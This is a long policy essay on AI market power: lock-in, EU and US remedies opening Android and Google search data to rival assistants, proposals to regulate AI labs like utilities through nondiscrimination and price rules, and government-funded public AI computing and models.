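A chatbot's memory of a user is harder to move. Some chatbots keep notes on a user's job, family and preferences, and a new chatbot starts without them. EU data protection law lets people move data they provided to a company, but regulators' guidance excludes what the company inferred from it. A chatbot's own notes about a user may therefore fall outside that right.

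Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a customer's own examples, similarly makes it harder to switch labs. The customer can take the examples to another lab but usually not the adjusted model, so they have to pay for the training again. The leading labs' terms also restrict customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model.

Agents are probably the hardest to move, because a lab may store their files, run their code, manage their permissions and keep the records of past jobs. A customer's staff also learn where a model tends to fail and how to instruct it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) describes a form of lock-in that arises when this experience does not fully carry over and staff have to adjust their work to an unfamiliar model.

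The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, removes one part of this work by giving AI products a shared format for connecting to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a customer database. Connecting five AI products to twenty tools could take 100 separate connectors without the protocol, but takes 25 with it, one for each product and each tool. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and Anthropic later handed it to a foundation that several companies support. The protocol does not move memory, fine-tuned models or the design of an agent from one lab to another.

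The labs had good reason to agree on this standard without a law, because every lab's product becomes more useful when it connects to more tools. A lab gains much less from letting customers take their memories and agents to a competitor, so voluntary standards for such transfers are least likely to appear, and a mandate could add the most there.

Consumers may face a stronger kind of lock-in. All the major AI companies have released personal agents since mid-2026. Colville (2026) argues in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that Google, Microsoft and Meta can tie theirs to products people already use. Colville lists 29 Google products, from Gmail to Android, and 18 from Microsoft. A lab that owns no email service or operating system needs permission to access the same information.

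### Leaving a cloud provider

The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud services since 12 September 2025. Customers can leave with at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if that is technically impossible. Providers may currently charge customers no more than the provider's own cost of the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all. They can still recover the cost of moving data between two clouds that a customer uses at the same time.

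For basic computing and storage, the old provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get a comparable service on the new cloud. For databases and other software, it must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. It does not have to reveal trade secrets or rebuild its product on a competitor's system.

The Act's definition of a cloud service probably covers many AI models and agent tools that companies host for their customers. A customer could then take away its documents, prompts and answers, but probably not the fine-tuned model, because the provider could call it a trade secret.

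AWS and Microsoft have waived their switching fees, but many large customers sign contracts for several years, so it is too early to tell whether more of them will leave. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter duties for many custom-made services under contracts that predate the Act. Customers with custom-made software often find it hardest to leave.

### Opening Android to other assistants

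The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give other companies free access to the phone features that the gatekeepers' own products use, among other things. On 16 July 2026 the Commission set out what Google must do for AI assistants on Android, which about 60 percent of European mobile users have.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, many of them available almost exclusively to Gemini, Google's assistant. They let an assistant respond to a spoken phrase, understand what is on the screen and complete tasks in other apps, such as ordering food. Google cannot reserve them for the phone's default assistant, and it must offer new functions to rivals as soon as its own services get them.

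In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) supports this duty by comparing assistants with search engines. Google paid phone makers, browsers and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, which kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve. She argues that reserving phone features for Gemini could have the same effect, because most people use only one phone. She expected the Commission's April 2026 draft to prevent a monopoly in AI services if the EU enforced it. Her argument applies better to consumers than to businesses, whose software can reach any lab's model without going through a phone.

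The final decision gives Google more control than the draft did. For five features, Google may require rivals to be certified as meeting privacy, security and integrity standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that these features are the most valuable to a rival because they let an assistant read data across apps and act in them. Google also approves any outside certifier and can suspend an assistant that it believes could cause serious harm. Some conditions, such as having "advanced reasoning capabilities", are hard for a regulator to check. But the Commission requires Google to publish its final terms by 1 May 2027, decide each application within four weeks and impose no further commercial conditions.

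Google has until 1 August 2027 to open the features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once. The draft had set most deadlines for January 2027. The lead in business AI changed hands in about a year, so a rule that takes more than a year to apply may come after many users have settled on an assistant. Google appealed in September 2026, but the appeal does not by itself delay the deadlines.

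The Android decision does not cover Apple, which is a large gap because most people who don't use Android use iPhones. Apple announced a partnership with Google over Gemini in January 2026, and Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate that deal if Apple does not open its own system to other assistants.

The DMA may also leave out AI companies that own no large platform. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, from ICLE, a research centre sceptical of much digital regulation, notes that ChatGPT and similar products do not clearly fit any type of service the law covers, however popular they become. The law can make Google open its phones to ChatGPT but probably cannot make OpenAI help users move their memories to Gemini.

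Regulators have so far handled access to messaging apps under ordinary competition law. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude companies whose main service there is an AI assistant. Italy's competition authority imposed temporary measures, and the European Commission and Brazil opened inquiries. The ban mattered more to small services such as Luzia, which had no distribution of their own, than to ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot.

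### Sharing Google's search data

Chatbots often search the web before they answer, so the quality of their answers depends partly on a search engine. Google has had more than 90 percent of the European search market for decades and learns from what its users type and click. Since March 2024, the DMA has required it to share some of this data in anonymous form with other search engines.

Google's first offer was of little use to rivals. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months (Rijo 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). This removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries, and the European Commission found "no meaningful uptake". A small search engine already sees plenty of common queries, so it probably needed the rare ones most. The Commission's order of July 2026 changed most of the terms (European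 Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data).

| | Google's first offer | Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy test | At least 30 users typed the same query | Google removes rare terms, and at least 1,000 users share each combination of location, device type and language |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As little as seven days |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
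| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they offer web search |
| Price | Google wanted one based on the data's value | Google's extra cost of sharing, plus a limited return |

A lab can use the data to improve its chatbot's search but not to train a general-purpose model. To qualify, it needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU and must pass an independent audit every year. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million.

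Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that Google has every reason to delay the programme or make the data less useful, because it earns very little by selling the data at cost and could lose customers to the companies that buy it. The order provides no temporary access while the parties settle the price. Google also has to judge whether applicants are under the control of a risky foreign government, which is normally a job for public authorities.

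Google planned to issue data samples in November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe*, and must start sharing the full data in January 2027. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google has asked the EU's General Court to suspend the data-sharing order, arguing that sharing would seriously harm users' privacy.

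A similar US remedy has moved no faster. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, part of its index of web pages and some data on how people use its results. Google must also sell them search results for a limited time while they build their own systems. It cannot sign exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app, but it can keep paying to be the default search engine.

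Both sides appealed. Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. More than a year after the ruling, they still disagree about what Google has to do. Google told the trial court that enforcers were demanding more than the court's order required, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

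### What happened when Microsoft had to open Windows

Microsoft's experience suggests that such delays are normal. A 2002 US court settlement required it to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its servers, so that other companies' servers could work with Windows computers too. Microsoft took so long to produce adequate documentation that the court extended its supervision until 2011.

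The Commission imposed a similar duty on Microsoft in 2004, and the two spent years fighting over its terms. Microsoft first asked for 2.98 percent of a licensee's product revenue for the technical information. A competitor with €10 million in annual sales would have paid €298,000 a year. In October 2007, after losing in court, Microsoft agreed to a single payment of €10,000. The next year the Commission fined it €899 million for the earlier prices, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

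The information helped Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows computers. But Microsoft's share of the server market had kept rising during the dispute, so the remedy came too late for many of the companies it was meant to help.

A simpler duty worked better in 1993, when US businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone companies. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T cut its toll-free prices in response. A telephone number is easy to define and move, whereas the Windows protocols needed thousands of pages of explanation. An AI user's saved conversations are likewise easier to define and move than an agent that depends on a lab's tools.

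### Security and frozen standards

Google's main objection to the Android decision is security. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps deep access to the system could cause a catastrophe. An assistant that can read messages and control apps could do great damage if a malicious web page or email tricked it. But Gemini already has deep access and carries a similar risk. The concern justifies testing every assistant, but it is a weaker reason to let Google decide which of its competitors pass.

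Search records can identify people even without names. In 2006 AOL published supposedly anonymous search records, and journalists identified people from the sequence of their searches. Under the Commission's final rules, the shared data therefore omits exact times and links no more than three queries from the same user. The rules also raise the minimum group size from 50 users in the draft to 1,000. These changes make the data safer but less useful to rivals.

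A mandate can also freeze a technology that is still changing. The Model Context Protocol went through three revisions in 2025, and a regulator could hardly have kept up. The Commission partly avoids this problem by requiring Google to achieve certain results on Android, often without specifying the interface. Wolters Kluwer objects that a promised result is much harder for outsiders to verify than a documented interface, which they can test themselves. The Data Act takes a middle course by requiring cloud software providers to follow common standards about a year after the EU adopts them. That approach could suit AI memory and agent settings once a common format exists.

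ICLE objects more broadly that regulators cannot yet predict where AI is going, and that OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly although large platforms had more data and money. This is a good argument against detailed rules for the labs, but a weaker one against mandating access to phones, because Google and Apple have controlled nearly all smartphone operating systems for more than a decade.

### How labs might respond to a mandate

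Leasing rules can discourage a telephone company from building a network, and a duty to share could likewise make research less profitable. Xu and colleagues examine a less obvious response, in which a lab changes its prices. Their economic model has an established lab, a company that builds an application on the lab's AI model, and a new lab that enters in the second of two periods. The established lab chooses its fee and how much technical information to publish. Publishing more makes its AI model cheaper to adapt, but also makes the new lab's easier to adopt later.

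The lab's choice depends on how much the application company learns from using the lab's model. If the company learns little, the lab expects to lose the customer, so it publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. If the company learns more, the lab keeps the high fee but publishes less, which makes leaving harder. If the company learns a lot, the lab charges a low fee to encourage use and can publish more, because the company's experience with the model is enough to keep it as a customer.

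A law that requires full openness can raise a company's costs by removing the lab's reason to offer a discount. Suppose the lab charges the company $6 per user and adapting the model costs another $3, for a total of $9. The mandate cuts the cost of adapting to $2, but the company can now leave so easily that the lab drops its discount and raises its fee to $10. The total rises to $12, so the company invests less and serves fewer users. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the loss in the first period exceeds the gain from easier switching in the second. In other cases the mandate does no harm or helps.

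The trap can disappear if the company can reuse its experience with another lab's model, because the established lab then finds it harder to keep the company as a customer. This favours helping customers take their work with them over forcing labs to publish everything, although labs may then offer fewer discounts to new customers. Subsidies can also backfire, since in some cases a small subsidy for using AI leads the lab to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

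These results come from a theoretical model with only one established lab. Anthropic and OpenAI already compete for many of the same customers, so if one raised its fee after a mandate, it could immediately lose business to the other. The trap is probably less likely when several labs have similar AI models than when one lab is ahead.

### Which companies would gain

Rival labs would gain the most from access to Android, because it would remove an advantage that Gemini has regardless of its quality. Meta and Microsoft could also benefit, but they would be competing with Google for the same users.

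Search data would mainly help companies that are already well established. OpenAI should easily meet the user threshold and can pay for annual audits, but a new lab may not be able to do either. Microsoft, which has its own search engine, could also apply. The Commission lets Google charge very large search companies a higher price, which limits how much those companies would gain.

A duty to export memories and agent settings would help customers, but it could strengthen the large platforms. If a ChatGPT user could move everything to Gemini in a minute, Google could invite every Android user to switch. Smaller labs would benefit much more if they could offer the same transfer on Android phones, so the duty would work best if they also had access to Android.

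Forcing labs to publish their models would probably favour cloud companies. Alibaba, for example, charges customers to run its free Qwen models on its cloud. If Anthropic had to publish Claude, Amazon and Google could sell access to it without sharing the revenue, and Anthropic would lose much of the income that pays for research.

Compatibility could lower the labs' own costs for chips. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that Nvidia's chips depend on its proprietary software, CUDA. A lab that has written its programs for CUDA must adapt and retest them before it can use another company's chips. If those programs ran equally well on other companies' chips, Nvidia would find it harder to keep its wide margins, and labs that rent its chips could pay less.

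## Should AI labs be regulated on price and access, as utilities are?

Utility regulation limits whom a company can refuse to serve and what it can charge, without breaking the company up. For AI, access rules make the most sense, because labs now compete with many of the software companies that buy their models, and Anthropic has already cut one of them off. Price control fits the industry badly while models change every few months. The usual method of setting prices also rewards a company for buying more capital than it needs, and a lab could avoid a cap on one kind of fee by raising another.

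### What utility law requires

| Part of utility law | What a utility must do | What it might mean for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Supply anyone in its area who will pay | Sell its models to any lawful customer |
| Nondiscrimination | Offer similar customers the same terms | Give outside developers the same prices, speed and model versions as its own products |
| Regulated rates | Charge only prices that a regulator approves | Base subscriptions and token prices on its costs |
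| Entry control | Get permission before it starts or abandons a service | Get a licence before it sells a frontier model |

Entry control also protects the company, because its competitors need permission too. Samuel Insull, an electricity magnate, wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted". Phenomenal World (2026) explains that he wanted to stop cities from taking over the business.

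Besides electricity and water, *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) counts railways, airlines, telephones, banks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses as utilities. Lawmakers had no checklist and reasoned by analogy with businesses they already regulated. Sitaraman finds that utilities tend to share three features. Other activities depend on them. They sell a service, which a customer cannot buy second-hand if the provider refuses. And something limits competition, such as natural monopoly or oligopoly, network effects, high switching costs or a need for suppliers to connect with one another.

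Frontier AI fits the description of a utility fairly well, because many businesses depend on it and its costs may keep the market to a few labs. McNish (2026) sets narrower conditions for utility regulation, including products that barely differ and a supplier that has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough. Labs meet neither condition, since many customers pay for two models and the leading lab changed in 2026.

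Sitaraman stresses that lawmakers never regulated every industry the same way. For AI, he asks which layers of the stack need regulation and which tool suits each. The research centre he directs, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), had earlier proposed structural separation, nondiscrimination rules, interoperability rules, and public options for cloud computing and data, but not price controls. His work with Narechania applies separation and uniform prices mainly to cloud companies.

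Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, recently proposed controlling entry by licensing AI companies through federal charters like those of banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework would also require safety testing, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026). Licensing can keep out new competitors. Between 1938 and 1978, the US board that controlled airline entry did not approve a single new airline for the main long-distance routes. A charter that required expensive testing would similarly favor Anthropic over a start-up, unless the requirements rose with company size.

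### Labs that compete with their customers

Nondiscrimination rules began with conflicts of interest. English courts imposed a similar duty on inns by the fourteenth century. Tech Policy Press's *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recounts how US railways secretly gave Standard Oil better rates than other shippers. Congress began to regulate railways in 1887.

AI labs also have a conflict of interest, because they sell models to companies whose products may compete with their own. Nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, were building their products around AI, and nearly all of them depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, note that all three labs also sell applications. Anthropic has its own coding agent, OpenAI has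 been buying companies in coding, personal finance and health, and Google builds Gemini into Gmail and Maps.

The main evidence of abuse concerns Windsurf, a coding tool whose default model was a version of Claude. In April 2025 Windsurf had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI began talks to buy it for about $3 billion. After news of a deal appeared in May, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end access to some Claude models. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools. A spokesperson said Anthropic was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, while Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

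OpenAI's purchase later fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another coding company bought the rest of the company. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including Claude. Having other models to sell helped it survive, and a company that depended on one lab might not have.

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, use this case to argue for a nondiscrimination rule and include a draft law. The draft would bar a lab from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers, a phrase adapted from the 1934 law on telephone companies. The ban would cover prices, speed, limits on use, reliability and access to new versions. It would apply to a lab's own products, its investors and the companies it has invested in. Labs could still charge more for faster or better service if they offered it fairly.

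| What a lab could not do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Refuse or slow down a customer because it competes with the lab | Anthropic cut off Windsurf in 2025, and in January 2026 it stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool |
| Give scarce computing power to affiliated companies first | FTC staff found that a cloud company had put a start-up's access to chips behind that of its partner lab |
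| Use a customer's private business information to compete with it | A common fear among developers, but Ramzanali and Rajan cite no case at a lab |
| Charge customers for switching models or using several | Common in cloud computing, but they cite no case at a lab |

The case for a rule therefore rests on a few incidents, and even these have other possible explanations. Labs often forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones, so Anthropic may have had a better reason to block xAI, a rival lab, than to cut off Windsurf. Labs can also run short of capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Under the draft law, a lab short of chips would have to ration its own coding agent on the same terms as its customers' products.

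Equal token prices would not always protect a developer. Suppose a coding tool needs $150 of tokens a month for each user, and the lab sells its own agent for $100 a month. If the tool company matches that price, it loses money on every user, although it pays the same token price as everyone else. The lab can record the same $150 charge for its own agent, because that money only moves within the company. A regulator would have to check that the agent's price covers the published price of the tokens it uses. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft has no such test, although a developer could argue that the pricing gives the lab's agent an unreasonable advantage. Current US antitrust law would probably not help the developer, given the Supreme Court's 2009 decision on AT&T's broadband prices.

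The draft is also too broad. It applies to every company that offers a foundation model, however small, and defines such a model loosely enough to include an email spam filter. A new lab offering a special discount to win its first large customer would face the same limits as Anthropic. A threshold based on market share or revenue would remove most of this problem. Another clause bans bundling a model with any product the model does not need, which could outlaw a subscription that combines a chatbot with a coding agent.

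Ramzanali and Rajan see an act of Congress as the most direct way to impose the rule. The FTC could try to write it under its existing powers, but they expect that the rule would then be challenged in court. Their draft leaves open which agency would enforce it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency, because the government now relies on laws written for other industries. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bans similar conduct by large platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

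### Refusing a customer on safety grounds

A duty to serve could force a lab to supply people it considers dangerous, so its exceptions are important. Ramzanali and Rajan would let labs refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary and those on US sanctions, export-control or national security lists. They would also let labs act against fraud, malicious use and security incidents.

Their wording does not quite achieve this. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the law requires a lab to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses labs from protecting against misuse instead of allowing them to. It looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

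Careless customers pose a harder problem. An AI lab could have good reason to refuse a laboratory that ran an AI agent without supervision, even if the laboratory was not malicious and broke no law. Staged releases, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos, raise a similar question. The draft covers the availability of new versions, so a company without early access could complain of discrimination. Anthropic would have to argue that the organisations it chose were in a different position from ordinary customers because they were preparing their defences.

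An explicit exception for reasonable safety measures would settle such cases, but a lab could misuse it to keep out competitors. The draft's transparency rules would help by requiring labs to publish their policies on refusing service. If a lab applied the same published safety test to its own products as to its customers, it would be hard to accuse the lab of using safety as an excuse.

### Regulating prices

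US regulators traditionally set a utility's prices so that it recovers its costs and earns a fair return on its capital. Each year the company can collect

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + s × K

where K is the capital it has invested and not yet recovered, and s is the rate of return the regulator allows. Dividing this sum by expected sales gives the price.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson identified a flaw in this method. If investors require a return of r, the company's profit above that return is (s – r) × K. When s is higher than r, the company can raise its profit by using more capital, even if it could do the same work more cheaply another way.

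Suppose a lab needs to serve more customers. It can buy $1 billion of chips that last four years, or pay engineers $50 million a year to make its models run more efficiently on the chips it has. Investors require an 8 percent return, and the regulator allows 12 percent.

| Cost in the first year | Hire engineers | Buy chips |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $50m | – |
| Depreciation | – | $250m |
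| Allowed return | – | $120m |
| What customers pay | $50m | $370m |
| Lab's profit above the 8 percent | $0 | $40m |

If hiring engineers were cheaper than buying chips, an unregulated lab would hire the engineers, but a lab regulated like a utility would earn more by buying the chips, as long as its customers had nowhere else to go. Economists who tested this prediction on American power companies in the 1970s got mixed results, partly because regulators can refuse to let companies charge customers for waste. Waste would be harder to identify at an AI lab, because regulators knew roughly how many power plants a city needed, but nobody knows how much computing power the best AI research needs.

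The effects of regulation would also depend on whether leased equipment counted as capital. Anthropic rents most of its capacity and has signed $321.4 billion of leases that have not yet started. If a regulator counted only what Anthropic owned, the company would have a reason to buy data centres instead of renting them, which would favour rivals that already own theirs. If leases counted too, an allowed return 4 percentage points above the cost of capital could eventually be worth up to $12.9 billion a year to Anthropic, giving it an even stronger reason to sign for more chips than it needs.

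Research spending would also be hard to regulate this way. Many US states let a utility charge customers only for investments that are "used and useful". Most of a lab's research compute goes to experiments and models that it never releases, so a strict test would prevent the lab from recovering most of its research costs, while a loose one would let it charge customers for almost anything.

Price caps avoid some of these problems. Britain introduced them for its telephone company in 1984, limiting price rises to a set amount below inflation and letting the company keep any savings it made. In AI, though, a cap can become irrelevant within months. The average token price for Ramp's customers fell so fast in 2026 that a cap at the March average would have been 69 percent above the market price by September. A lab could also obey a cap on token prices by answering requests with a smaller, worse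 model.

### Why a cap on one fee may fail

Labs charge for AI in several ways, so a regulator who limits one charge may only shift the profit to another. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier, which charges each firm a fixed fee for access and a further fee for each unit of AI it uses.

Usage fees raise the cost of making each product, so consumers pay more. Access fees raise what a firm must earn to break even, so fewer firms enter and consumers have less choice. The study's assumptions imply that the number of firms is

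N = E / (σ × (F + φ))

where E is what consumers spend on the firms' products, F is each firm's other fixed cost, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily consumers switch between products. If E is $12 billion, σ is 4 and F is $10 million, the market has room for 300 firms. An access fee of $10 million cuts that to 150.

An AI supplier can charge a firm no more than the firm saves by replacing workers. Suppose AI saves a firm $100,000 a year in wages, and the supplier charges it $80,000 in usage fees and a $20,000 access fee. If the government caps usage fees at $50,000, the supplier can raise the access fee to $50,000 and still collect $100,000. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically uses both fees and that capping one shifts profit to the other. Regulating both can make the country better off, especially if the government also helps displaced workers find productive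 jobs in fields such as health care and education. Without such measures, workers can be harmed when cheap AI replaces them and again when a supplier with market power raises its price.

Labs already charge both by the token and through flat subscriptions, so they could realistically get around a cap this way. The rest of the study fits the United States less well. The study assumes that all of the money leaves the country, but American shareholders receive part of the labs' profits. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI also limits what either can charge. The case for regulating both fees is therefore stronger for a country that imports AI and depends on one lab, though a small country may have little power to set a foreign company's prices.

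### Would regulation slow AI down?

Goldstein and Salib oppose price and quality regulation even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's theory of innovation, in which companies invest in research because a better product earns monopoly profits until someone else's invention replaces it. Goldstein and Salib conclude that innovation is fastest in a "sweet spot", where companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from success. They think AI may already be close to it, because the leading labs can earn high profits for a few months before cheaper models catch up.

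Their second argument is that a regulator would lack the knowledge to set a lab's prices well. It would have to decide what quality customers should get for the money, and so which research is worth funding, when leading researchers disagree deeply about what will work next. Goldstein and Salib would instead let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. Rate regulation would also be slow. US utilities often wait most of a year for a decision on their prices, and by then a better model might have replaced the one under review.

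Regulation can also outlast its purpose. Goldstein and Salib cite an economics textbook's account of the railways, which lost much of their cost advantage when trucks spread in the 1920s. Congress kept regulating the railways and in 1935 extended its price and entry controls to trucks. It kept most of these controls until 1980.

Supporters of utility law reply that innovation outside the labs matters too. Sitaraman argues that reliable service at fair prices encourages the businesses that depend on it to invest, and that utility law often aimed to speed up an industry's growth. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a concentrated AI industry would probably stifle innovation. The AT&T breakup gives this reply some support, because it led other companies to patent more.

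Ramzanali and Rajan also doubt that frequent changes of leader protect customers. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for the few months it is ahead. A start-up that loses access to the best model during those months may not survive until another lab takes the lead.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Goldstein and Salib object to price and quality control, but they say little against nondiscrimination rules, which let a lab charge a high price as long as it charges similar customers the same. Under such a rule, labs would lose some of the profit from favouring their own applications, but regulators would not have to choose between lines of research. The idea of a sweet spot also leaves open how many labs are enough. Goldstein and Salib describe roughly four companies at the frontier, but two now receive most enterprise spending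 on model APIs.

Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a March 2026 white paper, *After the AI Crash*, which lists utility-style regulation among the reforms Congress should consider after a crash. Waiting until then makes sense for price control, because if only one lab survived, customers would have no alternative and the lab would face less pressure to spend its profits on research. But a nondiscrimination rule would do little good after a crash, because many of the start-ups it was meant to protect could already have closed.

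## Could a public option discipline private labs?

A public option is a service that government provides or funds alongside private suppliers. Several governments now pay for AI computing power or models, and some supporters hope this will also restrain private labs' prices, as public power companies did for American electricity in the 1930s. Today's programmes are far too small to do that at the frontier, but they give researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. A government could probably pay for a model some months behind the leaders.

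### How a public supplier holds prices down

A private lab cannot charge more than its customers would lose by switching to the public service:

highest private price = public price + extra value of the private model

The two agents described earlier finish 82 percent and 36 percent of their tasks. If a finished task is worth $100 and a failed one nothing, an attempt is worth $82 on average with the first agent and $36 with the second. If a public lab sold the weaker agent for $5 an attempt, a private lab could still charge up to $51 for the better one. If the public agent finished 78 percent of its tasks at the same price, the private lab could charge only up to $9.

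The public supplier also needs enough capacity, because customers it turns away have no alternative. A public lab could avoid this problem by publishing its model so that any cloud company could run it.

A public supplier's accounts can also help regulators judge whether private prices are fair. Regulators know little about what a lab's work should cost, and a public lab doing similar work would give them a figure to compare with private labs' prices. The comparison could mislead them if the public lab had cheaper capital or wasted money.

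### Public electricity and broadband

Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1932 that federal power would be a national yardstick "to prevent extortion against the public". The next year Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which built dams and sold their electricity through local public distributors. TVA set a household rate of 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 used each month. A typical American household used about that much and paid about 5.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, so TVA's rate would have cut the household's monthly bill from about $2.75 to $1.50.

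Commonwealth and Southern, which owned the neighbouring private utilities, soon cut its rates. William Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, compared utilities in the 1930s and found that public ownership and competition were associated with lower prices, while state regulation made little difference.

TVA's share of the fall is hard to determine because the average household price fell across the whole country, to about 3.8 cents by 1940. Private companies also called the yardstick unfair because TVA paid no federal income tax and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. In 1939 TVA and local public distributors bought the main private utility in Tennessee for $78.6 million, so the public supplier replaced its competitor in much of the state.

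City-owned internet networks have had similar success on price but often lose money. Talbot, Hessekiel and Kehl (2018), in *Community-Owned Fiber Networks*, found that the public network was cheaper than its private rivals over four years in 23 of 27 American communities, but their study does not show whether the rivals cut their prices. Yoo and Pfenninger (2017), in *Municipal Fiber in the United States*, examined the accounts of 20 networks and found that 11 were spending more cash than they took in. Only two were on course to recover their costs within the network's useful life.

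TVA did not have to develop a new product every few months to stay competitive, as a public AI lab would, because its electricity was as good as anyone else's and its dams lasted for decades.

### What governments are building

In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) surveyed programmes run by nine governments, counting the EU as one, and identified four approaches.

| Approach | What the government does | Examples | Main weakness |
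|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Gets services from private companies | The US research resource, India | Can strengthen companies that already dominate |
| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and research institutes | Canada, New York's Empire AI | Needs long-term funding to compete for staff |
| State-corporate fusion | Works through companies it owns or influences | China, the United Arab Emirates | Public benefit is hard to tell from private gain |
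| Public option | Owns and runs the service | Japan's ABCI computing system | Needs sustained spending and expert staff |

The effect on private labs depends mostly on whether a government supplies computing power, offers a model, or buys shares. Governments often combine these approaches.

### Public computing power

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation, which runs it. Private companies provide much of what it offers. Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners. Because NAIRR relies on donations from the leading suppliers, it is unlikely to put pressure on their prices.

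A White House-led task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over NAIRR's first six years, according to MeriTalk's *AI Task Force Asks Congress for $2.6B to Stand Up R&D Hub*. New funding has been much smaller. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR, as Bruch (2026) reports. The month before, it had announced a $100 million programme of regional AI hubs. The president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF by 54 percent, to $4 billion, but give $1.2 billion to seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*.

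California passed a law in September 2025 to plan CalCompute, a public computing project, but had not funded it as of spring 2026. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) describes CalCompute as a public cluster of AI chips for start-ups and non-profit researchers. A 14-member group must design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but the state cannot appoint the group until the legislature provides funding, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project.

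Californian colleges have built a smaller system themselves. CENIC AIR had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses in March 2026, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026). Each college owns its equipment, and the centre and its partner CENIC run the shared system. Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some colleges are also designing alternatives to ChatGPT while still using commercial products.

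The European Union's plan is much larger. In 2025 the European Commission set out plans to raise €20 billion, including private money, for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Nvidia's chief executive estimated that OpenAI's planned 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems would contain four to five million chips. All five European sites together would have roughly a tenth as many.

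India's programme comes closest to TVA's yardstick. Ten companies provide more than 18,000 GPUs at a discount for three years, and the government uses the lowest bidders first. Sitaraman and Parek report that these prices are below the world price, which may lead the companies' other customers to ask for the same prices. But favouring the lowest bids also encourages companies to offer old chips.

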